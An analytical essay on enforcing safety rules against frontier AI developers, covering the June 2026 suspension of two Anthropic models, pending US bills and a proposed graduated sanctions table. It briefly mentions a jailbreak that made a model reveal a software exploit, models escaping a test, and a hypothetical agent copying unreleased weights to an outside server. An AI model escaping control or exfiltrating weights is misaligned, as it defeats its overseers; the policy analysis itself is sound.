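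### Ten weeks between models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. METR (2026) published its evaluation of the next version, Mythos 5.1, twelve weeks later, on 1 September, and its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after that, on 9 November.

Enforcement has been much slower. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, enough time at this pace for one new model and most of another. The state has announced no action on the first SB 53 complaint, which is more than nine months old. A pyramid with five steps of four months each would take 20 months, by which time a developer could have released eight more models and the final sanction might concern a product that nobody uses any longer. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, which suggests that the gap between enforcement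 and development could widen, although METR's staff said that anything from 1.3 to three times would not have surprised them.

Outside checks can keep up with AI developers when someone plans for them. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, and it recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before it published them. The slow part of enforcement is building a case and deciding to act. For example, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent more than seven months on a memorandum without finishing it.

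Speed matters more when regulators cannot repair the damage afterwards. A refinery that leaks benzene can fix the valve and pay for the clean-up. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give three reasons in *Frontier AI Regulation* why AI is harder to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after its public release, and models can spread quickly. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, regulators cannot recover them by issuing an order.

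Escalating sanctions begin with a conversation and a warning letter, which make sense only if everyone survives the first breach and the regulator will have another chance to act.

Suppose there are five developers, and a gentle first response raises each one's chance of a serious breach by 20 percentage points. That means one extra breach on average. If a breach does $10 million of damage, gentleness costs $10 million, and the savings in legal fees and goodwill may well be worth it. Now suppose instead that one breach in a thousand leads to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is

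5 × 0.2 × 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Yet in about 999 cases out of 1,000 nothing happens, and the regulator would look back and conclude that persuasion had worked.

Fines imposed after the event cannot solve this, because no developer could pay a large enough one. Economists calculate the fine by dividing the harm by the probability of detection, so $1 trillion of harm with a 50% chance of detection would call for a $2 trillion fine.

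All of this depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is invented and which nobody can measure. At one in a million, the expected cost falls to $1 million, and escalation looks acceptable again. People who disagree about AI enforcement are often disagreeing about this number. The argument from irreversible harm applies to breaches such as skipping a test for dangerous abilities, leaving weights unprotected, or removing the filters from an agent that can reach the internet. It gives no reason to treat most breaches on record so far harshly, because breaches such as missing risk tiers or a vague report could not have caused a disaster by themselves.

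### Approval before release

If a first breach may do too much harm to allow, a government can try to check the model before its release. Anderljung and colleagues proposed, as one option, requiring developers to have a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. They thought self-regulation was an important first step but unlikely to be enough. The results of a risk assessment would determine whether a company could release the model freely, release it with safeguards, or not release it at all. A regulator would not need to detect a breach, prove it and then escalate, because the company could not release the model without the regulator's agreement.

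Critics answer that the regulator would need a standard to apply and that none exists. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise to use in regulation. Anthropic has pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, is serious enough to act on.

For a company with $81 billion in annual revenue, a 30-day review would also cost about $67 million if the model under review would raise revenue by 1%, and about $1.7 billion if it would raise revenue by 25%. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overregulation, and their contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could afford a licensing process more easily than a start-up could.

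Supporters can reply that much of this cost comes from falling behind a rival. If every developer waits 30 days, nobody falls behind, although customers still get the model later. The more serious gap is that release checks do not cover models a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased one in the Hugging Face attack.

A strict regulator could also wrongly approve a model, because people keep finding new abilities in models after release. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat the assessment when significant new information appears, which again raises the question of what should happen to a company that doesn't.

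### The June suspension order

The US government used an extreme sanction against Anthropic in June 2026, although Ayres and Braithwaite had warned that a regulator whose only real sanction is extreme will never dare to use it. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

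According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

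Both stretched the department's legal authority. It appeared to treat a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. It also treated remote access as an export, although three of its advisory opinions had taken the opposite view of cloud software and Congress was still considering a bill to give it that power. There was no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement that covered every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

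The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. This is the company's account of its own product, and the government never published its own. Amazon was a partner in Anthropic's security programme but also a competitor, since it develops frontier models too.

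| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order setting up voluntary reviews of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | The department exempts trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
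| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

During the 18 days of controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it reports blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also blocks more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research. California got less than that from OpenAI in the nine months after its first complaint. Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, and Mayer Brown's account together indicate that on 26 June OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it is hard to refuse an official who has just taken a rival's product off the market.

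So a government's power to switch off a model is credible, at least for a few weeks. The restrictions were first relaxed for organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which suggests that dependence on a model limits how long a government can keep it switched off.

The directive had serious faults as a sanction. No official had accused Anthropic of breaking a safety commitment. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's lawyers, writing soon afterwards, had to infer its legal basis from press reports. Hengesbaugh, in *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*,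 found the order surprising so soon after a White House policy built on voluntary participation, and advised businesses to plan for models becoming unavailable without notice.

A developer can comply with a rule only if it knows what the rule is. The June order gave other companies a reason to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department, but very little information about which safeguards would keep their models on the market. It may also have discouraged some researchers from reporting flaws by showing that a report can get a product banned. Anthropic has since invited outsiders to submit jailbreaks, so reporting will not necessarily decline.

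Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", with rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. Anthropic had just lost its two newest products, so it had an obvious interest in calling for such a process and in having its competitors face the same rules. But supporters of fixed thresholds and supporters of escalation could both accept most of this proposal, and neither group would accept the way the Commerce Department acted in June.

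## How an escalation rule for AI developers could be written

Congress is considering several bills that would give the federal government a statutory way to stop an unsafe model, but it has passed none of them. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, sets high maximum fines but does not raise them for repeat breaches. Anyone drafting an escalation rule for AI developers will therefore have to write most of it themselves, although the bills offer possible answers to some of the questions involved.

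### The proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test. As introduced, the bill would fine developers up to $1 million per violation and count each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, such as a theft of model weights or a loss of control. The largest developers, roughly five companies, would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier that reports on them at least every six months.

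The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, even one a company uses only internally, if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days, and the company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and PolicyRisk lists prison terms of up to ten years for doing so wilfully.

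*Congress moves at tech pace*, a mostly admiring review from the Canary Institute, finds several gaps. The Secretary would not have to act on a report. The office receiving the reports could not demand documents and would have no appropriated budget, and the Secretary could dismiss its head at will. Employees who reported an incident would have no protection against losing their jobs.

The July text would also have displaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. One of its sponsors, Scott Peters, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that he preferred uniform standards to a "fifty-state patch[work]". Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were then negotiating their own draft, which would also override state laws. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other groups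 urged Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. By 4 December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and neither it nor two newer rival bills would displace stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a different bill on 24 September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. By early October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote. The bill departs from the administration's reliance on voluntary pledges, so it is doubtful that the president would sign it. The penalty also looks small, since a developer with $81 billion in annual revenue takes in $250,000 in less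 than two minutes.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a proposal that has no bill number. He asks for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and the pace of development, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Under his proposal, the government could block training it judged too risky, but he calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

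Amodei's ideas have met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that a leading company wants rules that suit itself. Critics could also point to a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers, which Politico had obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would displace some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators. But its threshold for blocking a model, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, is the same as the FRONTIER Act's.

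| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In the House since July, since revised | Suspension of a model, with up to $10 million a day for defiance |
| Schatz and Warner's bill | In the Senate since September | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | New in the Senate | No release without the government's approval |
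| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Power to block dangerous models |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | In a Senate committee since September 2025 | At least $1 million a day |
| Amodei's outline | Essay | Power to block risky training |

### What counts as one violation

Under the July text, a developer that filed an incident report ten days late would owe up to $10 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. Daily counting increases the penalty without requiring proof of a second offence, and it suits breaches that the company can end by complying. It has no effect on a momentary breach, such as a false answer to an auditor.

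Penalties that grow daily also discourage late reporting. A company that realises on day 200 that it should have reported something already owes up to $200 million, and its lawyers may advise it to say nothing. A drafter can avoid this by cancelling most of the accrued penalty if the company comes forward before anyone else has noticed. Similarly, people in aviation who promptly report their own near misses almost always escape discipline, and the Canary Institute's review recommends this approach for AI.

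### Which breaches add up

New Jersey's water law mostly adds up violations involving the same pollutant at the same discharge point. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a separate count for each model, but Anthropic has recently released a new version about every ten weeks, and each would start with no recorded violations. A single count for the whole company avoids that problem but adds together unrelated violations, such as a late form and a security lapse. Counting by duty is a reasonable compromise, so that three failures to report would add up whichever models they concerned.

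A developer's count of breaches must also carry over when the company reorganises. The July text's emergency orders bind a developer's affiliates and whoever takes over its business, and they cover models made by modifying the suspended one. Applying the same wording to the breach count would stop a company from shedding its record through a sale, as one of the mines did.

One event can breach several laws. If an agent escapes and the developer reports it late, California, New York, Illinois and the EU may each have a case. If all four found a breach, a rule that counted findings instead of events would count one mistake four times. Counting events requires a record shared across jurisdictions. The FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large developers, which could also list their proven breaches, though the July text does not provide for that.

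The July text suspends a state's lawsuit while the federal government sues over the same violations. The state's case resumes only if the federal one ends without a binding decision on the merits. This prevents double punishment, but it also lets federal officials take over a case they would prefer to lose quietly. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* raised this problem about an earlier draft.

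### How long a breach counts and how long a company has to fix it

A six-month look-back window for counting earlier breaches would cover two or three models at the current pace of releases, and a five-year window about 26. A company could wait out a short window to avoid escalation, but a long one would hold it to the conduct of people who may have left, under a framework it may have rewritten several times. If a two-year window runs from the date of the breach, a company that hides a breach for two years avoids having it counted, so the window for a concealed breach should start when someone discovers it.

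A cure period lets a company fix a breach before it is penalized. That suits a missing document, which the company can supply, but not a skipped safety test on a model that millions of people are already using. If the cure period is available every time, a developer can file nothing until a regulator asks, then file within the deadline and never be penalized. Limiting the cure period to the first breach of each kind, or to breaches the company reports itself, closes most of that loophole.

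Under the July text, when an outside verifier recommends a repair to one of the largest developers, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough, and the developer must send the government a summary of the verifier's findings, including that judgement, within 30 days of receiving the original report. The penalties apply to failing to send these documents. Whether the developer must make the repair depends on regulations that the Commerce Department has yet to write. Until those regulations exist, a company could truthfully tell its verifier that it intends to do nothing and owe no fine for that.

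### Minimum responses and skipped steps

Almost all the penalties in these laws and bills are maximums, so a court could fine a developer one dollar for a third serious violation. The exception is the 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises its penalty for noncompliance as "at least $1,000,000 per day". A minimum protects against timid officials and soft settlements, but it also gives officials who think it excessive a reason to find no violation, which is roughly what happened with the mines.

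Even the highest maximum fine, $10 million a day, may be too low. A developer with $81 billion in annual revenue takes in about $222 million a day, so the fine would be 4.5% of its revenue. If a suspended model brought in more than $10 million a day, the company would take in more by defying the order than it paid in fines for a single violation. The order therefore needs prison terms to be credible.

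Some breaches are too serious to start at the lowest sanction. The FRONTIER Act allows an emergency order without an earlier offence, but its threshold is very high, and the Hugging Face attack probably did not cause enough harm to meet it. To cover breaches that fall between a late form and a mass-casualty risk, a drafter has to specify which ones start at a higher sanction. A short list is easy to apply but will leave some serious breaches out, while a general phrase such as "serious breach" covers them all but lets lawyers argue in every case about whether it applies.

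### Coming back down

Each emergency order under the July text would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the company met them. The order would also expire automatically. Wells Fargo's growth cap had no expiry date, so the bank had to prove that it had improved. Expiry protects a company from officials who forget about it or bear a grudge, but a rich company can wait out 45 days, or even 90, without fixing anything.

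Months without a breach are a poor test of whether a developer should move back down an ordinary step on the scale. A developer that releases nothing for a year has had little chance to breach its release commitments. Two consecutive releases that each pass an outside audit would be better evidence, and this test would give the company a reason to grant auditors access.

### Who decides, and who hears the appeal

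The FRONTIER Act leaves the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, the same office that switched off Anthropic's models in June. But the act would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it would rule out a repeat of the June order on those grounds. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the same week, would give the power to Homeland Security, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

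Aviation separates the office that receives confidential reports from the board that investigates crashes and can subpoena evidence. An escalation rule could also separate roles, with an investigator establishing whether a breach occurred and someone else choosing the sanction. According to the Canary Institute's review, such a body needs to be established by statute. An executive order created the federal Cyber Safety Review Board, and a departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025 in the middle of an investigation. This is an argument for Schatz and Warner's permanent board, even for those who oppose its fines.

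The hard part of designing appeals is deciding what happens while one is pending. If a breach does not count until the appeal ends, companies will contest every breach, as mine operators did. If a sanction takes effect at once and the company wins a year later, it cannot recover the lost months. Under the July text, an emergency order takes effect when the company receives it. The company can then demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can go on to the federal courts in Washington. An escalation rule could count a breach from the day of the finding, remove it if the company wins its appeal, and require a fast hearing before any release is delayed.

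### Three late reports

Suppose that in one year a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue reports three minor incidents two, three and five days late. Nobody was harmed, and its engineers were still working out what had happened.

The fixed threshold described at the beginning would bar a company from releasing new models for 90 days after a third proven breach in five years. If the next model would have raised revenue by 1%, the bar would cost the company about $99 million, as a penalty for reports that were ten days late in total. The company would also learn to classify fewer events as incidents.

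A graduated rule does better here. The company gets a letter, then a public notice, then a modest fine, but this process is slow. If each step takes four months and the company misses reporting deadlines in February, April and June, it will have committed all three breaches before the first letter arrives. The regulator then has to decide whether to count breaches that came before any warning.

A negotiator would ask why the reports were late and probably find that nobody had authority to file before the investigation finished. If that explanation is true, fixing the problem is the best of the three outcomes. If the company is instead testing how much lateness the regulator will accept, the negotiator may need another year to find out. Meanwhile, other developers, who never hear about the conversation, may try the same thing.

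### One concealed incident

Now suppose an agent at the same company, which has a clean record, copies part of an unreleased model's weights to an outside server. Staff delete the copy two days later and tell nobody. Six months after that, an employee tells a reporter.

Under the fixed rule, the company gets one strike for the concealment and no other penalty. It would have received a harsher penalty for filing three forms late. A designer could fix this by counting concealment as three strikes, but only if they anticipated the problem.

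Under a graduated rule that starts with the mildest sanction, the regulator first sends a warning letter. Most versions let the regulator start with a stronger sanction, and a good regulator would. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also had that option, but they were still drafting a private memorandum when the bank failed.

Negotiated persuasion works worst because it depends on the company telling the regulator what went wrong, and this company has just shown that it won't. After an apology and a new reporting procedure, the regulator would still be relying on the same people.

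The fine in the FRONTIER Act's July text would work fairly well here. The report was due within 72 hours, so after about 183 days the company would owe up to $180 million. But the emergency power would probably not apply, because the copy was gone and the danger may no longer have been imminent. The bill would not have protected the employee.

The two cases conflict because a harsher penalty for a breach requires a larger extra penalty for hiding it. With a $1 million penalty and a 20% chance of discovery, the extra penalty has to exceed $4 million, which daily fines can do within five days. With the $99 million release bar, it has to exceed $396 million, which is more than a year of daily fines at the maximum. The release bar, which was too harsh for late reports, would also make developers more likely to conceal incidents.

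### Automatic minimums with discretion only upwards

A combined rule would set a minimum sanction for each breach and let the regulator impose a harsher one. It would treat reporting faults separately from serious breaches, such as skipping a promised test for dangerous capabilities, leaving model weights unprotected or hiding an incident. The figures in this version are invented.

| Finding | Automatic minimum | What the regulator may add |
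|---|---|---|
| First late or incomplete report in two years | Public notice and 14 days to correct it | A fine |
| Second | Outside audit of the company's reporting, at its expense | A fine |
| Third | Fine of 0.01% of annual revenue | Inspectors on site, or a delay to the next release |
| Grave breach that the company reports itself | Two-week delay to the next release | A longer delay, or limits on internal use |
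| Grave breach that the company conceals | Twelve-week delay and inspectors on site | Suspension of the model |

The delays follow from the earlier condition that the chance of punishment times the length of the delay must exceed the weeks gained. If a breach gains one week and the company confesses, punishment is certain, so a two-week delay is enough. The average delay from hiding a breach must then be longer than two weeks. With a 20% chance of discovery, the delay for a concealed breach must exceed ten weeks, so the rule sets it at twelve.

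The company with three late reports would get a notice, an audit and a $4 million fine, and could still release its next model on time. The company that hid the stolen weights would be delayed by twelve weeks, even if the regulator were sympathetic.

### What could go wrong with it

The twelve-week delay rests on a guess about the chance of discovery. If that chance is 10%, the delay has to exceed 20 weeks, and developers would gain from concealing breaches under this table. A legislature could let the regulator revise the numbers each year, but then companies would lobby the regulator every year. The legislature would also have to decide whether the regulator may raise the numbers, lower them, or both. The July text lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it, and the Canary Institute argues for the reverse in its review.

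Officials who cannot reduce a sanction can still classify the breach as less serious. Most disputes would then be about whether a breach was grave, and officials would avoid opening some investigations that could lead to a twelve-week delay nobody wanted to defend. Publishing the reasons for each classification, and having an inspector general recheck a sample, would make this harder but would not prevent it.

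Automatic sanctions also need staff to apply them, as California's water boards discovered. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same point about a proposed federal test before each release. Under the proposal, a developer could go ahead with the release if the testers missed their deadline, so the strength of the check would depend on the agency's capacity to keep up.

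An escalation rule would give companies a stronger motive to promise less. If breaking a specific promise delays a release by two weeks, lawyers will take the specific promises out, as Anthropic's thin compliance framework already suggests. The July text partly addresses this, since the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every framework and review them each year. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies went further and asked for safety standards written by the government itself.

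The minimum delay would sometimes make people less safe. If the delayed model fixes a flaw in the one already on sale, people would use the flawed model for twelve more weeks, and a regulator without discretion could not shorten the delay. An exception for safety fixes seems unavoidable, but developers would then describe their next models as safety fixes to qualify for it.

Delaying a release also matters less to a company that gets most of its advantage from using the model in its own research. To affect that company, the rule would have to cover internal use, where inspectors would find a breach much harder to detect than a product launch.

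The regulator's discretion to exceed the minimum sanction is also the part of the rule most open to abuse. An official with a grudge could follow the automatic notice for a late report with the heaviest sanction on the list. The rule could limit the regulator to one step above the minimum unless a court approves more. But if the copy in the stolen weights case had still been online, the regulator would have needed a judge's approval that night to go further.
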